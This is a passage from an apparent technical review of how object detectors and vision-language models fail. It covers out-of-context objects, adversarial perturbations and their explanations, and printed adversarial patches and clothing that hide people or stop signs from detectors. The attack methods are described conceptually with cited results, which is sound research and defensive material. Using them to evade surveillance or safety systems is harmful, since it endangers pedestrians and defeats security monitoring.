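| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.0 | 72.5 |
| OWLv2 | 86.5 | 72.0 |

The drops here are between 8 and 15 points, far smaller than in the 50-question test. The two detectors lost more points than the two language models.

Smaller objects explain some of the remaining drop. Small objects make up 45 percent of ORIC-Bench but 28 percent of POPE. GPT-5 correctly answered "yes" for about 88 percent of the objects present in POPE and 71 percent of those present in ORIC-Bench. If its accuracy at each size had stayed the same, ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes would have lowered the figure to about 85 percent. The mix therefore accounts for about 3 of the 17 points, and Qwen3-VL's figures give a similar share. This correction is rough, because objects within the "medium" group can still differ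 sixteenfold in area. ORIC-Bench mostly avoids vague words by using COCO's own class names.

Another test in the same study measures missed objects and false reports separately. When the questions asked about unexpected objects instead of randomly chosen ones, Grounding DINO's recall on "yes" questions fell from 95.5 to 91.6 percent. When they asked about expected but absent objects, its recall on "no" questions fell from 85.5 to 53.1 percent. The detector still found most of the out-of-place objects, but it often reported absent objects that seemed likely. Its error rate depends on the confidence needed to count as a "yes", which the researchers set at 0.25. GPT-5's recall also fell slightly more for the absent objects, by about 12 points, than for the unexpected ones, by about 10.

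Training can reduce these errors. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL on 600 similar questions about other photographs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. An answer earned one point for being correct and another for having the right format. The model's macro F1 rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the gain came from inventing fewer objects, as recall on the "no" questions rose from 84.7 to 89.8 percent. The model barely improved at finding unexpected objects, with recall on the "yes" questions rising only from 74.6 to 75.9 percent.

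### When the surroundings help and when they distract

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in a photograph, such as a laptop in an office, with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. They then asked vision-language models to name the object in a marked region. The models named about 80 percent of the original objects and about 40 percent of the badly fitting ones.

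Context probably accounts for less than half of that difference, because accuracy was still only about 50 percent when the new object fitted the scene well. The replacements came from a much wider range of objects than the originals, and the scoring rejected near misses, such as "truck" for a car. Accuracy was about 10 points higher for replacements that fitted the scene well than for those that fitted badly. The editing itself doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy, because the models did as well as before when the generator replaced a laptop with another laptop.

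The researchers also covered parts of the images with random noise. Noise over the surroundings helped the models name objects that didn't fit the scene, and the heaviest noise helped most. When moderate noise covered the object instead, accuracy fell to about 50 percent for original objects and almost to zero for replacements. An office scene is enough to guess that a blurred shape on the desk is a laptop, but it doesn't help identify an object that is unexpected there, such as a ham.

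One of the models, LLaVA-OneVision, gave more weight to an object's region when the object didn't fit the scene, even if it then misnamed the object. So such a mismatch can change how a transformer weights an image without a second pass over it.

Removing the background can help one model and hurt another. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) replaced the background of ordinary photographs with plain grey. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy at naming the object rose from 62 to 71 percent, while InternVL3.5's fell from 91 to 76 percent. The models chose from eight names, and each wrong name came from a different kind of scene. A model that recognized a kitchen could therefore often pick the right name with little information from the object itself, which may explain part of InternVL3.5's drop.

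### Do recent models still make these mistakes?

Results on ordinary pictures look much better. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Each model wrote a one-sentence description of each of 100 COCO photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. The older models often missed or misnamed important objects in the film stills, but the newer ones almost never did, and their descriptions were about as good as the best human ones. The newer models also did well on 100 photographs that had never been online, so they had not simply memorized the film stills.

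This doesn't contradict ORIC, because the two studies count different things. Murlidaran and Eckstein considered only objects that mattered to the best human description. If a model left one out, they asked follow-up questions, such as whether a certain person was holding an object, and counted a detection error only if the model still couldn't find it. Such a question directs the model to part of the image. ORIC deliberately uses smaller objects and misleading questions. So a model can describe nearly every ordinary scene correctly and still report a ball on an empty baseball field.

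ORIC also covers models only up to 2025, so its results don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 make these mistakes. The decade study doesn't show this either, because its pictures weren't chosen to contain out-of-place objects.

### A pattern in the corner of the picture

An attacker can try to use an object's surroundings to change a detector's output. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) did this in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* with an adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed to make a model err. Many such patches are placed on the object, but this one was in the top-left corner of the picture and touched no object of the targeted class.

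The researchers started with a black square covering less than 6 percent of the image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to lower YOLOv2's score for a class, such as "aeroplane", wherever an object of that class appeared. They used half of the available images to compute one patch for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and tested it on the other half. Average precision across the classes fell from 76.9 to 56.2. For aeroplanes it fell from 79.3 to 29.7, but for dining tables it hardly changed. The patch can make the detector miss much of a class, but rarely all of it.

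A white square, random noise or a picture of an out-of-place object in the same corner had almost no effect. The result for the out-of-place object agrees with the elephant study, in which an ordinary object that covered nothing seldom affected the detection of other objects. The computed patch doesn't need to resemble anything that belongs in a scene, so it probably works more through feature interference than through the detector's learned association between aeroplanes and runways.

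Saha and colleagues tried several ways to make the detector depend less on distant pixels. The simplest was to shrink the filters in the later layers to a single position, so that receptive fields stopped growing. Another was to train on images with random objects pasted into them. Their preferred method measures how strongly each position in a feature map influences a box's score, and then penalizes the share of influence that comes from outside the box.

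| YOLOv2 version | AP without the patch | AP with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Single-position filters in later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trained with pasted objects | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Penalty for influence from outside the box | 76.1 | 64.8 |

With the smaller filters, the patch had no effect, which is strong evidence that it works through large receptive fields. But the detector also lost 17 points on normal images, partly because it had fewer weights and handled large objects badly, so the loss doesn't measure the value of context alone. The penalty lowered the score on normal images by less than one point and recovered about 40 percent of the performance lost to the patch.

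Removing context would also remove a way to catch attacks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a system to learn which objects and backgrounds normally go together and flag labels that break the pattern. If someone alters a stop sign so that Faster R-CNN labels it a speed-limit sign, the zebra crossing beside it makes the new label suspicious. In most tests, the system would rank a randomly chosen attacked region as more suspicious than a normal one over 95 percent of the time. It might well also flag a correctly labelled elephant in a living room, since that label breaks the pattern too.

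## How can an invisible change make a detector miss everything?

The corner patch that Saha and colleagues computed was easy to see, and it made YOLOv2 miss only some of the objects in a class. An attacker who can edit every pixel can do far more damage without leaving a visible pattern. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described this effect in networks that classify whole images. They altered photographs of different things so slightly that the copies looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled every copy "ostrich".

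This kind of change is called an adversarial perturbation, a small change to many pixels, computed to make a model err. Random noise does much less harm. When researchers added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a network still identified about half correctly. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

### Searching for the worst small change

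An attack on a detector is a search for the most harmful change within a fixed limit:

maximise L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the image, δᵢ is the change to one pixel value, and ε is the most that any value may change. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the detector's classes and boxes are. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

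A common limit on the change to each pixel is 8 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, so a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. People can still recognize the objects easily, though such changes may affect them in other ways.

A 1000×600 photograph has 1.8 million pixel values, too many to try every combination. The attacker instead uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each value increases. Software computes the gradient for all the pixels at once by working backwards from the loss through the layers, as it does for the weights during training. This is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

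The simplest method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient was positive and down where it was negative:

δ = ε · sign(gradient)

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, because the best direction changes as the image changes. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/4, which did more damage than any other step size they tried. If ε, the limit on how far a pixel can change, is 8 levels, each step is 2 levels. A pixel that starts at 120 and keeps a positive gradient goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there. If its gradient turns negative, it moves back down.

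### Thousands of boxes have to fail together

A classifier gives one answer per image, so an attack only has to change that answer. A detector scores thousands of candidate boxes, and it can still find the object if the attack leaves one good box intact. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, gave two more reasons to expect detectors to be hard to attack. A detector chooses its own boxes, and many detectors resize the features inside each box, which could disrupt the attack's carefully computed pattern.

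Despite these obstacles, a small change to a single photograph made Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign. When the researchers changed only the sign's pixels, the detector labelled it a vase.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, solved the problem of the many boxes with a method called Dense Adversary Generation. It works on Faster R-CNN as follows:

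1. Collect the candidate boxes that overlap a real object and have a reasonable score for its class, and assign each box a wrong label.
2. For each box, subtract the score of the wrong label from the score of the right one, and add up the results.
3. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers this total, by at most half a brightness level.
4. Set aside the boxes that the detector now mislabels and repeat with the rest, for up to 150 rounds.

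A box that scores 6 for "dog" and 1 for the chosen wrong label adds 5 to the total. The method keeps working on that box until "dog" is no longer its highest-scoring label.

Changing the pixels also changes which boxes the detector's first stage proposes, and some of the new boxes might get the right label. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack, so that NMS deleted fewer boxes. This increased the average number of candidates per image from about 300 to about 3,000, so most new boxes lay within a few pixels of one already attacked.

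On PASCAL VOC, the attack reduced a Faster R-CNN's average precision from 72.07 to 3.36, although the typical change to a pixel was less than half a brightness level. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image, the changes were exactly as large, but the detector scored 71.97, almost the same as without an attack. The damage therefore depends on how the changes are arranged, and hardly at all on their size alone.

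### Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling

An attacker can also choose what kind of mistake the detector makes. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three targeted attacks. An earlier paper on the same method, *TOG* (2020), demonstrates them on SSD with a photograph of a person riding a bicycle:

- Vanishing: the attack lowers the detector's objectness, its confidence that a box contains any object at all. SSD found neither the person nor the bicycle.
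- Fabrication: the attack raises objectness. SSD reported a large number of inaccurate boxes, all with high confidence.
- Mislabelling: the attack changes the classes and leaves the other parts of the output alone. SSD drew the same boxes as before but gave them wrong names.

Mislabelling may be the hardest of these errors to notice, since the output still looks orderly. The researchers also computed a universal perturbation, one that works on many images, before they had the bicycle photograph. It also made the detector miss the person and the bicycle.

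Lébé and colleagues note that attacks can also target the positions of the boxes and the NMS step, and that some are designed to slow the detector down.

### How far the scores fall

Li and colleagues tested detectors that had no protection against attacks by altering images to raise the loss for the classes, the boxes or both. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels on PASCAL VOC and 4 on COCO. The table gives AP50.

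| Detector and test images | No attack | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SSD, VOC | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS (one-stage), COCO | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR (transformer), COCO | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Attacking the boxes alone usually does slightly less damage. One likely reason is that loosely placed boxes still count as correct under AP50, so the attack has to move a box a long way to cause an error.

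A detector that draws every box perfectly but gives each one the wrong label scores an AP50 of zero, so a score near zero doesn't have to mean that the detector outputs nothing. Li and colleagues found that their attack on the classes mainly made detectors miss objects and report objects where there was only background. Those detectors had trained on attacked images, though, so the mix of errors may be different for the unprotected detectors in the table.

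DN-DETR belongs to the DETR family, so its collapse shows that this failure requires neither NMS nor a purely local view of the image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) tested four DETR models and found a similar result. On two of them, a standard many-step attack reduced average precision to 0.073 and 0.060, where 1 is perfect, and the paper's own attack reduced it to 0.047 and 0.034.

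These tests provide little evidence about transformer backbones, because the DN-DETR model used here, like the two DETR models just mentioned, has a convolutional backbone with transformer layers on top.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny perturbations cause errors because networks behave almost linearly. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one.

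Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 8 levels is about 0.031. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, so all the changes push the unit's output the same way:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.031 = 3.1

With random changes of the same size, most of the pushes cancel out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

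√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.031 = 0.031

The computed change therefore has about 100 times the effect of random noise, even though it alters no pixel by a larger amount. With a million inputs, the ratio would be 1,000. This explains why Xie and colleagues' shuffled perturbations were harmless.

It also suggests that large receptive fields make a network more vulnerable. A first-layer unit in VGG-16 has 27 inputs, three colour values for each of 3×3 pixels, so the worst change has about 5 times the effect of a random one. A unit in the last convolutional layer depends on 196×196 pixels, or about 115,000 values. If all of these values affected the unit equally and the layers in between were linear, the worst change would have about 340 times the effect of a random one.

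Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier with no hidden layers. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. A one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99 percent. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits. This failure therefore doesn't require a deep network or a long series of one-way steps.

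Deep networks are only roughly linear. Most are made of many linear pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off, because the network sets negative values to zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked copy lie on different pieces, and that a network bends more often in the direction of a one-step attack than in a random direction. This counts against the simplest version of the linear explanation, under which the image and its copy would usually lie on the same piece.

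Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with detectors. Large steps along the gradient often stalled their search for a pattern that would hide a stop sign in many video frames, so they changed each pixel's value by only one level at a time. They think this happened because the gradient changes from piece to piece and is a poor guide over longer distances.

This evidence counts against the idea that a deep network acts as one big linear unit. Small changes can still add up within each piece, which may be why attacks that take many small steps work so well.

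### Can each layer make the change bigger?

A deep network could also enlarge a perturbation step by step. The sensitivity of a layer, which mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. Lébé and colleagues give the standard rule for a chain of layers:

sensitivity of the network ≤ l₁ × l₂ × … × lₙ

Here l₁ is the sensitivity of the first layer, and so on. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the whole network can multiply it by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

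That number is an upper limit, and the real sensitivity may be far smaller. For example, one layer might double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a sensitivity of 2, so multiplying their sensitivities gives a limit of 4 for the pair. But the second layer undoes the first, so the pair leaves every change as it was. Five such pairs make ten layers with a limit of 1,024 and a true sensitivity of 1.

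A change reaches the limit only if each layer outputs it in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Setting negative values to zero can also remove part of the change. For these reasons, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) warns that multiplying the layers' sensitivities can give a "very large and unrealistic" figure. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found in experiments that the product was well above the actual sensitivity.

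A high limit therefore doesn't prove that a network is easy to attack, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, but a low limit guarantees that small changes to the image stay small as they pass through the network. Some researchers design detectors to have a low limit.

The rule also gives no reason to expect that processing a signal a second time would help by itself. A second pass through the same layers adds more factors to the product, so it would have to correct the change rather than just pass it on.

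### Useful patterns that people don't notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that a perturbation changes patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice. In the arguments so far, the perturbation is instead noise that the network wrongly responds to.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero. With two classes, the label y is +1 for one, such as dogs, and −1 for the other, such as cats. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

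average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose a feature's score is positive when it points to the correct animal and negative when it points to the wrong one. If ear shape has an average score of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1, ear shape is useful and robust. If a fine pattern in the fur has an average score of 0.5 but an attacker can lower it by 2, the pattern is useful in ordinary photographs but points to the wrong animal after the attack. Ilyas and colleagues call this a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because both improve its accuracy.

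Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They chose a wrong class for each training photograph, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. They changed the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat".
3. They stored it with the label "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on normal, unaltered ones with the correct labels.

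The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. A network that learned nothing useful from it would be right about 10 percent of the time. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the new network was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training.

That result could have another explanation, because the changes might have made the photographs look very slightly more like their new classes in ways that people could recognize. The researchers ruled this out in a second version, in which they gave all photographs of one class the same wrong label. If every dog was labeled "cat", a network that learned the visible shapes would label real dogs as cats and do worse than chance. The network they trained was still right 43.7 percent of the time, so the perturbations must contain information that also helps with ordinary photographs.

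In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the features used by a network trained on attacked images. A new network given ordinary training on these photographs also resisted attacks fairly well, so changing the data alone was enough to make a network more robust.

The researchers don't claim that all perturbations work this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made perturbations that cause a network to make mistakes but contain nothing that helps a new network classify normal images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful. Researchers had extracted them from networks trained on labelled images, and the features might be less useful in other kinds of training.

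### Too many features for too few units

Another explanation starts with what researchers call superposition. A layer with 512 units can represent far more than 512 features if each feature is a pattern of activity across many units. ResNet-18, a common classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers.

The drawback is that the patterns overlap. Suppose a layer has two units and represents "fur" as (1, 0) and "grass" as (0.6, 0.8). To measure how much fur is present, the network multiplies each unit's value by the corresponding number in the fur pattern and adds the results. An image with grass and no fur gets a fur reading of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

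Overlaps in a large layer can be much smaller, and an ordinary image activates only a few features, so the errors usually stay small. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once. If 200 features each overlap with "fur" by 0.05 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the fur reading rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. The small effects add up as in the linear argument, but across features instead of pixels.

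Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in a toy network. ("Interference" here is between features inside a layer, not between an object and its surroundings.) Each input number was evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could check whether a change to the input had altered the right answer or only the network's output.

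Attacks worked when the middle layer had fewer units than there were classes. The researchers also used the overlaps to predict the most damaging change, and the actual attacks scored 0.92 to 0.97 for similarity to that prediction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the layer had one unit for each class, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any size of change they tried.

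The toy network was completely linear, so small changes could still add up. But with enough units, only changes that really gave another class more evidence altered its answer.

The results for realistic networks are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify images and passed the information through a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that makes the network label a truck as a car also shifts the scores for other classes, such as horse and ship. When that layer had two units for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded.

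The two-unit network also got only 58.7 percent of normal images right, compared with 89.3 percent for the ten-unit one, so the explanation works best for a network too inaccurate to be useful. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain the remaining attacks, but these correlations don't measure those overlaps. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes can too.

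Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, vulnerability generally rose as the networks packed in more features. Training on attacked inputs made the networks pack in fewer features. Other factors also mattered, since some networks were more robust than others with equally tight packing.

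Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18, using a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few features. In ResNet18's last stage, an ordinary image activated about 126 features on average, and an image attacked in many steps activated about 351. Their explanation predicts this increase, but the result doesn't show that the extra features caused the wrong labels. Layer outputs were easier to rewrite this way in versions of ResNet18 trained on attacked images, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because they couldn't measure superposition in a real network or change it directly.

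### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations overlap. Gorton and Lewis, for instance, accept the result of the mislabelled-photograph experiment but interpret it differently. In their view, an attack activates a jumble of features that share units with the target, and a new network can learn from those features because they are useful.

Experiments could tell these explanations apart by giving the network more room for its features without changing the training images, or by removing fragile patterns from the images without changing the network.

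| Explanation | Same images, more room for features | Same network, fragile patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up in a nearly linear network | Little improvement | Little improvement |
| Useful patterns that people don't notice | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Features share units | Large improvement | Improvement if the network then packs in fewer features |

The rebuilt photographs of Ilyas and colleagues are an example of the second kind, and linearity alone can't easily explain the improvement they found. The improvement doesn't settle which of the other two explanations is right, because a network with fewer patterns to learn may also need less superposition. Giving the toy network more room stopped the attacks, but none of these studies did the same throughout a full-size network. Adding units may not be enough, since a larger network could use them to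 store more features.

These experiments used classifiers or toy networks. For detectors, the most relevant evidence comes from transfer attacks, which use a perturbation computed on one model to attack another. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with an early backbone, ZFNet. When they applied these perturbations to a second ZFNet detector trained on entirely different photographs, its average precision fell from 56.03 to 25.40. The average precision of a detector with a VGG-16 backbone, trained on the same photographs as the first, fell only from 69.14 to 66.01.

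The backbone mattered more than the particular training photographs. Perturbations even transferred between tasks when the networks shared a backbone. Those computed on a VGG-16 network that labels every pixel reduced a VGG-16 detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33. Li and colleagues also found that attacks transfer more easily between detectors that share a backbone.

If attacks exploit patterns in the data, different backbones must learn rather different patterns from the same photographs. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled photographs made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often affected the kinds of network that had learned the most from those photographs.

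Attacks may also fail to transfer between backbones because each backbone arranges its overlapping features differently, an overlap known as superposition. In toy networks studied by Stevinson and colleagues, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5 to 98 percent as the arrangements became more alike.

We can't tell from the detector results which of these two is right. The two ZFNet detectors probably started from the same pretrained backbone, so they may have inherited the same patterns and arrangement of features. A fairer test would be to train each backbone separately from random weights and then compare how well attacks transfer.

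## Do printed patches defeat detectors in the real world?

The perturbations in the last section only work if the attacker can edit the image file. Someone who wants to get past a security camera usually can't do that, but can print a pattern and wear it. This pattern, called an adversarial patch, covers only a small area, but it doesn't have to be faint, so its pixels can take any value. Most patches go on the object itself, unlike the corner patch that made YOLOv2 miss aeroplanes.

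### A pattern that has to survive the camera

As with invisible perturbations, software searches for the pattern that most disrupts the detector. But a printed patch looks smaller from far away, narrower from the side and darker in the shade, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. The software therefore searches for a pattern that works well on average across many simulated views, a principle called Expectation over Transformation.

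Such patterns are much coarser than invisible perturbations. Lu and colleagues showed the difference by shrinking attacked images to half their resolution and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Faster R-CNN then found the stop sign in all 10 images with small perturbations, each made for a single image, but in only 8 of 110 images with a large pattern made to work in many views. Lu and colleagues suspect that small perturbations work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, while large patterns contain something the detector recognizes.

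### The dispute over stop signs

In 2017, a team led by Ivan Evtimov put posters and stickers on stop signs and got a road-sign classifier to mislabel them, even in video from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

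Their explanation was that the classifier's input made the attack unrealistically easy. The classifier received a 32×32-pixel picture, apparently cropped tightly around the sign, so the pattern always appeared at about the same size and in the same place. A detector's boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern's position within them keeps shifting. The researchers wrote that there was no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector.

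Two months later, Lu and colleagues, members of the same group, printed three altered signs, stuck them onto real ones and filmed them from a passing car. Two of the signs hardly worked, as Faster R-CNN found them about as often as a smaller ordinary sign nearby. The third had a much more extreme pattern, and the detector found it in 37 percent of frames, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary sign. But when the third sign was close and had sky behind it, the detector found it in 48 of 51 frames. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign rarely worked, even in digital images.

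Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) got much stronger results in *ShapeShifter*. They changed only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the word "STOP". In 15 indoor photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and from several angles, Faster R-CNN labelled one of their signs a person 13 times. They then drove towards the sign in a parking lot. In 405 frames of video, the detector labelled it a stop sign once and a person 190 times, and found nothing there in the other 214. It found the real stop sign next to the altered one in every frame.

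The detector labelled a less conspicuous version of the sign as a person in only 2 of the 15 indoor photographs. The signs also worked poorly on other detectors. One sign was designed to get any wrong label from Faster R-CNN, but six of seven other detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of it. So a printed sign can defeat a detector, at least when the attacker has access to that detector and doesn't mind people noticing the pattern.

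### Patches that hide people

People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in clothing, size and pose. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body. With the best patch, YOLOv2 found 26 percent of the people it had found without one. With a patch of random noise, it found 87 percent.

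Those percentages come from patches pasted into photographs. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed patch and report that it generally worked well if held in the right place, but they don't give a success rate. The patch didn't transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Another of their patches looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one, which fits the idea that large patterns contain something the detector recognizes.

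Clothing designed to fool detectors now works from more directions. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that its camouflage clothing evaded detection more than 90 percent of the time from most angles around the wearer in physical tests. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

Such clothing may not work for long, though. Liang and colleagues tested six detectors and five vision-language models on 41 photographs of people in adversarial T-shirts designed for older detectors. Each model found at least 95 percent of the people.

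### Eleven models, one test

Liang and colleagues then computed a new patch for each model, using full knowledge of that model. They tested the patches on 331 photographs, each showing one person, and placed the patch in the middle of the body. The patch was a square with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. In a 100×200-pixel box, it would be 50×50 pixels and cover an eighth of the box, leaving the head and limbs visible.

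A plain square in the same place can also make the model fail, because it covers part of the person. To separate this effect from that of the pattern, the researchers first pasted a grey square of the same size into the photographs. They counted only those in which the model still placed its box correctly, with an IoU of at least 0.5. The failure rate is the share of these in which the adversarial patch made the model fail.

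Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 photographs with the grey square, and on the same 20 plus 40 more with the adversarial patch. The raw failure rate with the patch is 60 percent, but this includes the 20 failures that any square would cause. The pattern could only make a difference in the other 80 photographs, so the researchers' method divides the 40 additional failures by 80, which gives 50 percent. Dividing them by all 100 photographs would give 40 percent, which is too low.

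They also sorted the failures by what the model output: no box, a box around the patch, or a box that fitted neither the patch nor the person. A box in the last group can still overlap the person, but not by enough to count as correct.

| Model | Kind | Failure rate (%) | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO26s | Detector | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
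| RT-DETRv2 | Detector | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| Grounding DINO Base | Open-vocabulary | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
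| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

Replacing a detector with a vision-language model doesn't reliably help, since two of the five models failed on more than half of the photographs. Relating distant parts of the image to each other in a single pass, as RT-DETRv2 does, doesn't reliably help either.

The low rates at the bottom of the table are partly due to how those models write their answers. InternVL3 and PaliGemma start each box with a special marker, so the patch can prevent a box by making the marker less likely. The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce some box, so the attack has to move the box far enough to count as wrong. A different kind of attack might do more damage to these three.

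The failure rates also depend heavily on the settings. Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-VL's failure rate from 20.1 to 95.6 percent. Rewording the request while leaving the patch unchanged increased the rate for MiniCPM-V, the most robust model in the table, from 9.2 to 42.7 percent. Grounding DINO Tiny's rate was 4.5 percent with a confidence threshold of 0.1 and 81.2 percent with a threshold of 0.4, but a lower threshold also lets through more false boxes.

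### Which failures are hardest to notice?

Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because the rest of the system can't easily tell it from a correct box. A box around the patch is also smaller than one around the person. If a car judged distance by box height, a 50-pixel box around the patch instead of a 200-pixel box around the person would make the person seem four times as far away.

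A missing box is easier to notice only if the system has some reason to expect a person. Every test photograph contained a person, but on a real street, "no box" is correct when nobody is there. A pedestrian the detector misses could therefore go unnoticed, unless they had already been detected by another sensor or in an earlier video frame.

The kind of failure can also change with the surroundings. The researchers applied the same patches to 999 street photographs taken from cars. Grounding DINO Tiny's failure rate was 62.1 percent, almost the same as before, but the share of cases with no box fell from 49.4 to 8.8 percent. The share with misplaced boxes, on the patch or elsewhere, rose from 14.2 to 53.3 percent. A safety check that only looked for missing boxes would have caught most of this model's failures in the first set of photographs but few in the second.

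### Pasted patches and printed ones

Liang and colleagues added all their patches to images digitally. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much this can matter. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object from about 300 positions on average. They compared the results with those from the usual digital shortcut, which warps a flat patch to fit the view and pastes it into the image.

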